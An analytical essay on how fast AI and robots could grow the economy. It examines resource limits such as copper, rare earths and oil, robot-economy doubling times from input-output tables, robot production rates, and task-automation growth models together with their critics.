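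| Grid connections | Speed up studies, move demand away from busy hours | **Pay for new lines and substations** | String lines and build substations |
| Machine tools | Schedule existing tools better | **Add manufacturing capacity** | Run existing tools at night |
| Construction | Plan sites, design for factory-made parts | Attract crews from other projects | **Add trained crews** |
| Copper | Redesign equipment to use aluminium | **Open new mines** | Run existing mines harder |
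| Rare-earth magnets | **Design motors that need less of the scarcest elements** | Open mines and separation plants | Little by itself |

*Bold marks the input likely to give the most relief over about five years.*

Intelligence is rarely the main remedy, but it could make other remedies work sooner. American utilities, for example, use about 73 per cent of their capacity on average, according to Federal Reserve data used in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. They keep much of the rest for the busiest hours. A data centre that cut its demand during those hours could use existing power stations, and an AI could decide which computing jobs to postpone.

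### Copper, magnets and oil

Fukuyama's warning that fast growth would soon exhaust farmland, water and energy concerns the supply of natural resources rather than delays at factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed answer, at least for energy and minerals, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that natural resources alone would not stop growth even in an economy that doubled about every year. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so large increases in its costs would slow growth very little.

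That argument covers higher mining costs but not a limit on how much mines can produce. If mining costs double, mining's share rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, which any economy could afford. But suppose mines can't expand at all while every other input grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 between mining and everything else, output still grows 9.2-fold. At 0.3 it grows 6.1-fold, and at 0.1, where almost nothing can replace newly mined metal, it grows only 1.7-fold. Binder's conclusion therefore depends on mines expanding roughly in step with the rest of the economy, or on manufacturers finding substitutes.

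For most metals, the ground holds enough for such an expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out Binder's calculations in full, treats copper as probably the most important constraint. Ore mined today is about 0.5 per cent copper, so a tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of ore. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy five times as large would need about five times as much in total. Miners would then be working ore of about 0.25 per cent, and a tonne of copper would take 400 tonnes of ore and about twice as much mining equipment as today. In an economy ten times as large as today's, the grade would fall to about 0.15 per cent. That is close to the grade of around 0.1 per cent at which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold.

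Long before that, high prices would push manufacturers towards aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. These increases in size are modest. Manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment, but AI could do that quickly.

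Rare-earth magnets, which are used in compact electric motors, including those in robots, are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets, the cheap alternative, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The world produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024 and has reserves of more than 90 million tonnes, enough for over 200 years at that rate, according to US Geological Survey figures in the same study. But the elements occur together in fixed proportions. Magnets that must withstand heat need a little dysprosium, and miners may have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of unwanted material to get a tonne of it, which makes it expensive but not unobtainable. Many buyers worry more immediately about who controls the mines and refineries.

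Binder concludes that oil is the one resource that would run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain that current technology could recover. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, more than current technology could recover. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

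An economy could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead. Binder estimates that this would lengthen the doubling time of a fully automated economy from about one year to nearly two at today's costs. The doubling time could be even longer, because Binder agreed with a reader of the longer study who objected that four hours of battery storage would be far too little for reliable solar power.

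### Decades of reserves and months of waiting

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, reach a much gloomier conclusion than Binder. They argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 per cent a year to 15 per cent, and that humanity would then exhaust every energy source on Earth within decades instead of millennia. The mathematics of steady growth supports their argument. Energy use takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3 per cent a year, 33 years at 15 per cent, and 13 years if it doubles every two years.

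A hundredfold increase in energy use would still be enormous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that better mining could supply enough material for it, and Davidson and Hadshar think there is room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. The physical limits in Nachtrieb and Smith's paper are real, but the economy would reach them only after it had grown far larger than it is today. They are therefore little help in judging whether superintelligence could double or triple output in its first ten years.

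Binder accounts for natural resources, since his tables record what each industry buys from mines, oilfields and power plants. He therefore avoids the mistake for which Capital as Power (2020) criticises economists, of supposing that the world could get along without such resources. His optimism depends more on his assumption that new equipment takes an average of one month to come into use and new structures six months, in an economy where robots do the work and factories have already adapted to rapid growth. Buyers today wait two and a half years for a large transformer, and Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation after AGI arrives to take about four years.

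Underground reserves also give little protection against a sudden interruption in supply. The Business Times' *US manufacturing steady in September, input prices increase* reports that American diesel prices reached a record in autumn 2026 during the war with Iran. About half of the world's recoverable oil was still in the ground at the time. Supply depends over a few months on how much fuel refineries and tankers can deliver, and over several years on how many wells, mines and factories people can build.

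## Estimating how long physical work will need people

AI-directed crews and fuller use of machines could raise physical output a few times over, but the hours people can work limit the gain. For output to keep rising after that, machines have to take over the physical work. How soon they can do that depends on how well robots work and how fast factories can build them.

### Robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would double in about eight years. Most of these robots are arms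 fixed in place. Industrial arms have had more precision and force than a human arm for over half a century, as Binder points out, but they couldn't see or plan, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

IFR (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24 per cent. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, such as moving goods around warehouses. The only robots widely used in homes each do a single job, such as vacuuming.

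General-purpose robots are much rarer. Suppliers sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI models. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, are testing them in single or double digits per plant. The small size of these trials suggests humanoids can't yet replace ordinary workers, though sales figures don't measure how fast the robots work or how often people have to step in. To compete with existing automation, humanoids still have to match its cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026).

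Price is probably not the main obstacle. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If today's robots could replace workers this way, firms would be buying far more than 7,000 a year.

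### How fast a robot economy could copy itself

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, assessed nine objections to very fast growth and left physical bottlenecks as an open question. Binder's August 2026 calculation is the most detailed attempt to answer it. He assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that no other technology improves. The limit on growth is then how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

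He measures this with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, one entry gives the value of the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and list 402 industries. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points.

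The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of installed machines and 50 cents of steel, and making $1 of steel a year takes $2 of installed machines. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $100 of machines in its machine works and $50 of steel, which takes another $100 of machines in its steel mills. If all the new machines go into expansion, they add $100 a year to a stock of $200, a growth rate of 0.5 a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles every 1.4 years. An economy with too many steel mills and too few machine works would grow more slowly until it corrected the balance. Von Neumann's method finds the mix that lets every industry grow at the same, highest possible rate.

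Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical account, applies the method to 398 of the American industries.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus doubled mining and fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
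| Plus consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

*Doubling times in years. Each row adds to the one above.*

These doubling times are short because a robot economy can reinvest so much. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, each round of investment would increase the capacity for the next. Data from other rich countries give similar results, with doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years in most of them when labour is free and plants run as they do now.

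In Binder's technical results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now, though he writes that such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly. Doubling every 2.1 years is still extremely fast by historical standards, but the cost of computing matters more than he suggests. He assumes that one $425,000 server can replace about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, replacing each worker would take about $327,000 of data-centre equipment, or nearly five years' pay at the $70,000 salary he uses.

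A reader of Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that factories for advanced chips might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that they make up only a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, though he conceded that he had not studied them in detail and that the problem might be hidden in a larger industry. Even with a small share of capital, these factories could limit growth if nothing can replace the chips.

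Other assumptions make the estimate too cautious. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how production methods could change to suit cheap robot labour. Firms would no longer need offices, and some would return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be preferable to a 2017 mill with five, because its equipment cost less per tonne of steel. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

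Construction delays make it harder to speed up growth further. Suppose each machine produces its own value in new machines every year, but the new machines take six months to come into use. The economy then doubles about every 12 months. If the machines become twice as productive, the doubling time falls to about 7 months rather than halving to 6, and each further doubling of productivity shortens it by a smaller percentage.

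### Why the first doubling takes longer

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. America makes too little machinery and metal to match that mix. In the mix that grows fastest, machinery rises from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to nearly 20.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts low. Electricity and other utilities take the longest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. If plants keep their present hours and new equipment comes into use immediately, utility output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and grows eightfold after 7.7. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling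 to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four.

Binder also modelled converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses, but this saved a few months at most, because most of them are already in use and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. The amount invested at the start matters little. In a simpler version of the model, if investors put 13 per cent of GDP into a robot-run sector each year, roughly what America now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, doubling still takes about twelve years, because the robot sector reinvests its own output and soon outgrows the outside investment.

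In the detailed model, an imaginary planner directs all investment, and robots can do every job from the first day. The four years therefore start when such robots exist, which could be well after AI has mastered cognitive work.

### Robot doubling times

The robot doubling time is how long a robot-run industrial base takes to double its stock of robots and supporting machinery. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would initially be about a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

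Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year, so they would take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their plants. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour, and expect better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This estimate is rough because it leaves out two things that Binder's tables account for. Many factories make goods like breakfast cereal, which can't be used to build factories, and manufacturing also depends on mines, roads and power stations.

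Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year and repay a $100,000 price in five months. But a fast-growing robot population would need new factories, and firms would pay heavily to build them in weeks. They therefore lengthen the time to one or two years, then roughly halve it because AI would remove the cost of the human planning and design behind each robot.

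Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison. Davidson and Hadshar are also less definite at the end of their appendix, where they expect initial doubling times "on the order of a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years while demand was strong. Two years is a reasonable starting value for robots, and one year is plausible if AI greatly improves planning and construction.

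Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of those takes a year, there would be 512 times as many robots in just over five years. Construction delays would probably prevent growth this fast.

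### Whether AI that can do remote work can run a robot

Binder expects AGI to bring capable robots with it, because an AI that can do every remote job should also be able to operate a machine. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He also points out that people have operated machines remotely for decades, to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, build structures under the sea and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, its hardware must be good enough for that work.

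Steering a robot over a network is a remote job, so an AI that outperforms people at all cognitive work would do it at least as well as the best human operator. But superintelligence need only be better at nearly all cognitive work, and real-time control could be an exception. AI has already produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, while carmakers are still testing humanoids a few at a time.

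Even a perfectly controlled robot would be only as useful as its body allows. Binder's best evidence is the split hook, an artificial hand with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, which amputees have used to farm and weld. But a farmer with a hook still has a shoulder that can feel resistance and often a second, natural hand, so the example shows that crude fingers can do a great deal when the rest of the body is human.

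We can test robot hardware without waiting for better AI by having people operate it remotely. A firm could buy a $30,000 robot and pay someone in a poorer country $5 an hour to steer it, replacing an American paid $30 an hour. The $25 hourly saving would cover the robot's price after 1,200 hours of work. If the hardware were good enough for most physical jobs, we would expect hundreds of thousands of these robots already. The tiny number of humanoids sold suggests that the hardware is still too clumsy or unreliable for most jobs, although slow connections between continents explain part of the shortfall.

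An electrician feels when a connector clicks into place or a cable snags inside a wall. A robot without good touch sensors can use cameras and try again, but this takes longer. The delay may be acceptable in many jobs, because a robot that takes three times as long as a person but works all 168 hours of the week still does 40 per cent more work than someone on a 40-hour week.

If a job has 200 steps and a robot completes each correctly 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes can finish the job with a much lower success rate per step, so better AI would help even if the robot's body stayed the same.

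Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to learn physical tasks later than cognitive ones, partly because companies already have vast written records of office work, while recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. This shortage of data should ease as robots spread. A fleet of 100,000 robots working continuously would gather 100,000 years of experience in one year, and every robot could learn from it.

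Elon Musk says almost all the components of Tesla's Optimus robot are new and have no existing supply chain, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Somebody has to build factories for the motors and gears, however good the control software becomes.

Binder is therefore probably right about robot control but too confident about robot bodies. Superintelligence would help engineers design better hands and sensors, but the engineers would still have to build and test them.

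### How many years it would take to make enough robots

America has about 160 million workers. If 66 per cent of their work is physical, as Epoch AI's task count implies, that equals about 105 million full-time physical jobs. A robot that works around the clock puts in about as many hours as four people, so about 26 million robots could do all this work if each was as fast and skilled as a person. For the whole world, the same calculation gives 675 million robots, assuming 3.6 billion workers and that three quarters of their work is physical.

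Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Shipments would have to double about every 13 months from 2026 to 2030. Reuters cites this forecast alongside IFR's much lower count for 2025. These numbers give a starting point for estimating the supply of general-purpose robots, though such robots don't need to look human.

| Time for yearly production to double | Enough robots for American physical work | The same, if robots work a third as fast as people | Enough for the world |
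|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 16 years | 23 years |

*Counted from a production rate of 90,000 a year, with no robots wearing out. The American columns assume that every robot made goes to the United States.*

On these figures, people would still do most physical work for roughly a decade after capable robots went into production, or less if superintelligence sped up factory building. If robots were so slow that three times as many were needed, the wait would grow only by the time it takes for about one and a half more doublings. A delay before robots are good enough to mass-produce matters more. If engineers need five years to make a reliable hand, that adds five years to every figure in the table.

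The number of robots grows faster in Binder's model, passing 20 million around year four, because the planner can direct the whole economy towards robots and heavy industry from the start. As a check, he cites Epoch AI's finding that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, which would be 4 to 12 times Bank of America's forecast.

### Whether people will always have essential work

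A robot shortage would end eventually, but some economists ask whether there is essential work that machines might never be able to do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that there is none. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Energy production and building maintenance are likely examples. He calls other work, such as hospitality or crafts, supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

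In the model, people or machines can do any task:

work done = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the computing power used for the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. For physical tasks, Q also includes energy, and Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need.

Suppose a machine uses $500 of computing and energy to do an hour of wiring, while an electrician charges $50. Firms hire the electrician. But if the rest of the economy keeps growing while the number of electricians stays the same, the price of wiring keeps rising. Once it passes $500 an hour, firms start using machines. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck task that machines can do at a finite cost, so machines eventually do a share of all essential work. Output then grows as fast as computing power does. People still earn wages, but no more than it would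 cost to replace them with machines, and their share of national income approaches zero.

Restrepo's result requires that α eventually be finite for every task and that total computing power grow without limit. Bara keeps the rest of the model but supposes that α is infinite for at least one essential physical task, or that computing power stops growing. In either case, people keep doing some essential work. In Bara's example with unlimited computing, workers keep a fixed share of income, equal to the weight of physical work in production.

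The disagreement depends on whether the cost of automating some physical tasks is infinite or just very high. Bara cites Moravec's paradox and suggests that energy or the need to react in real time might make some of them impossible to automate. The paradox is evidence for a high cost, but an infinite one is hard to believe because a human body does these tasks on about 100 watts. Laws that require a human to do the work are a better example of an infinite cost, though a government could repeal them.

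Bara's numerical example, in which physical work takes 92 years to automate, contains an error. It treats the world's AI computing capacity, about 10²² operations per second, as the number of operations available in a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so correcting the error cuts the wait to about 6 years. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers. For all American physical work, the wait would be about 33 years if computing power grew at Bara's 22 per cent a year, and a little over 9 years if it doubled every year.

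Neither model gives a date for capable robots. Restrepo assumes that each task becomes possible to automate at some point. His result is useful for the long run, but automating the last few tasks could take decades. Growth can continue even if some tasks always need people. With Bara's elasticity of 1, output in the example keeps growing at about half the rate of computing power.

### If people must still do one task in 20

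Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would matter little in the meantime. If people must still do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to that one. By then, he thinks, we would probably know how to automate it too.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, spread evenly over 20 tasks, so five of them do wiring. Robots then take over the other 19 tasks. If all 95 displaced workers become electricians, the economy can do 20 times as much wiring. If only a tenth of them do, it has 14.5 electricians and can do 2.9 times as much.

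| Share of work that still needs people | All displaced workers move into it | Half move | A tenth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

*Largest possible output as a multiple of today's, if every unit of output needs a fixed amount of the remaining human work.*

Binder's figure is conservative in one respect, because it assumes no way to use less wiring. In the CES formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling would be about 72 times today's output instead of 20 if every displaced worker changed jobs. If nobody did, it would be only 3.6 times, as in Jones and Tonetti's example. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people can change jobs.

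Restrepo's model accounts for this problem by limiting each worker to the tasks their skills allow. Binder's 20-fold figure follows if everyone can do every task, but displaced workers can't help if each skill fits only one task. Location matters too. A laid-off clerk in Manila can't wire a factory in Texas without a visa, and a clerk in Ohio may not want to move there. If half of displaced workers could learn the remaining task, and half of those lived close enough or were willing to move, output could grow about 5.8-fold.

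The workers also need tools, buildings and materials for the expanded task, and robots have to expand the other 19 tasks just as much. Robots could supply most of the equipment. They could also take over parts of the human task, such as carrying cable and drilling holes, so each electrician could complete more jobs.

The slow first doubling gives people some time to retrain. In Binder's model, if plants keep their present hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double, which is roughly the length of an electrician's apprenticeship. If the remaining task were in that industry, five of the 95 displaced workers would have to qualify in that time. But construction has to expand much sooner, because everything else depends on new factories and power stations, so electricians would probably be scarce in the first few years even if there were plenty of them later. Surgeons would take even longer to train,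 at least nine years after university in the United States.

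## Projecting growth and checking it against the data

If output has a ceiling, the annual growth added by approaching it depends on how long the economy takes. A doubling of output adds about 7 per cent a year if it takes 10 years, as in Epoch AI's example, and about 2.3 per cent a year if it takes 30. Even the slower increase would roughly double the usual growth of American output per person.

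### Why the order of automation matters

Growth would be slow at first and faster near the end. When tasks are complements, automating a few of them adds little because people still do most of the others. If machines with almost no running cost took over another 10 per cent of the economy's tasks every three years, and nobody changed jobs, the last steps would add much more to output than the first.

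| Share of tasks already automated when the three years begin | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 40 per cent | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 80 per cent | 10.4 | 26 |

*Per cent a year from automation alone. Each task counts in proportion to its initial share of income.*

The order in which tasks are automated matters because AI will probably automate cognitive tasks well before physical ones. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.5, automating all of it raises output by 50 per cent. If that takes five years, annual growth rises by about 8 percentage points during that time, then falls back until robots start automating physical tasks. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) spread the same gain over a decade and put it at about 5 points a year, though with compounding it is closer to 4.

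### Jones and Tonetti's task model

In the full model, firms can do each task with people or with machines, and they choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk and a computer program can each process an invoice for $2. A firm that switches to the program saves nothing that day. It gains in later years, because the program keeps getting cheaper while the clerk gets hardly any faster. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in an equation for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

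productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus any gains unrelated to automation. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the March 2026 version gives growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The −0.1 is the baseline, and the 3.6 means that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry the gap was at least 9.5 points. A baseline near zero is more plausible because the official figures already strip out the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

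They also calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no tasks beyond those machines already did in 1950. Even if machines had improved just as much, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would have been lost. Their January draft attributed essentially all past growth to automation, while *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half to it.

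These figures vary so much partly because nobody has a good historical record of which tasks firms automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. According to its answers, machines did 33 per cent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. In January, Jones and Tonetti called this method the weak link in their results. Their March robustness checks support this, showing that if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The elasticity matters less, since the gap is 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 and 6.2 at σ = 0.5.

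### From a few per cent to 13 per cent a year

Jones and Tonetti project growth by adding research to their model. Society spends a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The slow path assumes AI continues the historical trend for private business as a whole. The fast path assumes machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

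| Version | σ | Slow path: output above trend in 2040 | Slow path: output above trend in 2060 | Fast path: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4 | 19 | – |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 9.6 |
| May 2026 | – | 4 | 15 | 13 |

*Output per person in per cent above a constant-growth trend; growth in per cent a year. A dash means the version gives no figure.*

The May figures, from slides by Jones, are the most recent. On the fast path, output per person in 2040 is 3.2 times what it would have been on the old trend. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it, since no real economy could reach infinite income.

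The fast path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 per cent a year, but American output per person has grown at well under that rate since. If machines in general did not begin to improve like computers until 2027, growth would reach 13 per cent in about 2047. The path is more useful for showing how long such an acceleration takes than as a forecast for 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly ideas lead to further ideas through automation. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ, which is approximately

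Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With σ = 0.3, the 1.7 per cent rate of private business gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4 per cent gives about 2. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1.

In the January version, the slow path had a Φ of 1.40, so growth exploded, but only after about 178 years. By March, a lower elasticity and other changes had reduced Φ to 0.95, so growth instead settled at 19 per cent a year. Yet the projected gain by 2060 fell only from 19 per cent to 13 per cent. Economists can therefore disagree about whether AI leads to a singularity while making similar forecasts for the next few decades.

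In other models, growth accelerates sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones thinks automation will usually be slow, and points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years, counting from a 2005 desert race between robot vehicles.

### Critics on the pace of automation and the strength of bottlenecks

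Coey (2026) replied to the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He accepts the model as an account of past automation, but says that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago and that it isn't specific to AI. He suggests several changes, some of which would help more than others with physical work.

One change to the model would be to let researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines in general, whereas a real firm facing a shortage of electricians would pay for research into wiring robots. This omission is serious because the scarcer a kind of work becomes, the more an inventor can earn by automating it. The research would still require physical testing.

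Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, and separate AI research from other research so that AI could speed up its own improvement. Both changes would make cognitive automation faster, but they would raise output less than he hopes because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at any task. Millions of digital accountants would finish the cognitive tasks sooner, but the physical tasks would still limit output.

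He also doubts that AI will leave the parameters of research unchanged. For example, it might help scientists combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to find. Suppose this raised the relevant parameter, φ, from −2 to −1. If nothing else changed, Φ on the slow path would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But Φ had the same value in January, when projected output was only 4 per cent above trend by 2040. The change in φ would have to be much larger to affect the next decade.

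Coey's most important suggestion for physical work is that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. At that rate, a 60 per cent improvement takes about 94 years. Even cautious estimates for better-instructed workers and better-run firms suggest that AI-directed human labour might deliver it within a few years. In the model, output rises in proportion to such an improvement once firms have added matching capital, so the gain would be several times the 15 per cent that the slow path adds by 2060.

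The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, assuming that general-purpose robots will do ordinary human work by about 2030. It interprets Jones's slow path as placing such robots in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones about growth to that difference. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task.

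An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years, within the range Binder calculates for an economy run by robots. So the forecast is reasonable if the robots arrive on time and factories can build enough of them by the late 2030s. Its weak point is the evidence for 2030. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid increase in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, and expects the same pattern in physical work. But Bayesian Investor also says that robotics now depends mainly on ordinary hardware engineering, and the METR trend is little evidence of how fast engineers can build a reliable robot hand.

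The blog also claims that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity and little from the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's results suggest the opposite. The slow and fast paths in the March version both use σ = 0.3 and differ because machines improve at different speeds. The elasticity fell from 0.5 in the January version to 0.3 in the March version, but the slow path hardly changed. These results support the blog's focus on when robots arrive.

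Data could settle some of these disagreements. In 2023 people still did about 19 per cent of private-business tasks, by ChatGPT's count. By 2030 that share would be about 17 per cent at the historical pace and 14 per cent at the computer industry's pace. Bayesian Investor's forecast implies that people would no longer be needed for almost any task that growth depends on. Human researchers could repeat the count every few years. They might struggle to tell 17 per cent from 14, but they could hardly miss the change that Bayesian Investor forecasts. Trials with AI-guided electricians and mechanics could replace the assumed 0.5 per cent with a measurement. We won't soon learn from growth data whether a few tasks will always need people, because the slow paths with and without such tasks look the same for 75 years.

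### Three scenarios for 2026 to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues look at a much shorter period. They stop in 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics. In the model, AI directly affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 per cent of workers. It affects other workers, including electricians and cleaners, through wages and demand.

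The projection depends on three numbers for AI: the share of labour tasks it can affect, how often firms use it for those tasks, and how much it reduces costs each time. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks by 2030 and firms use it for those tasks 40 per cent of the time, so it is involved in 12 per cent of the work. Each use reduces costs by about 36 per cent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Since labour receives 60 per cent of income, productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 per cent. GDP rises by more because higher returns lead investors to supply more capital.

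| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks done with AI | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
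| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

*All figures in per cent. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year and overall unemployment would be 3.8 per cent.*

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Running the model on the median answers gives a result close to the substantial scenario.

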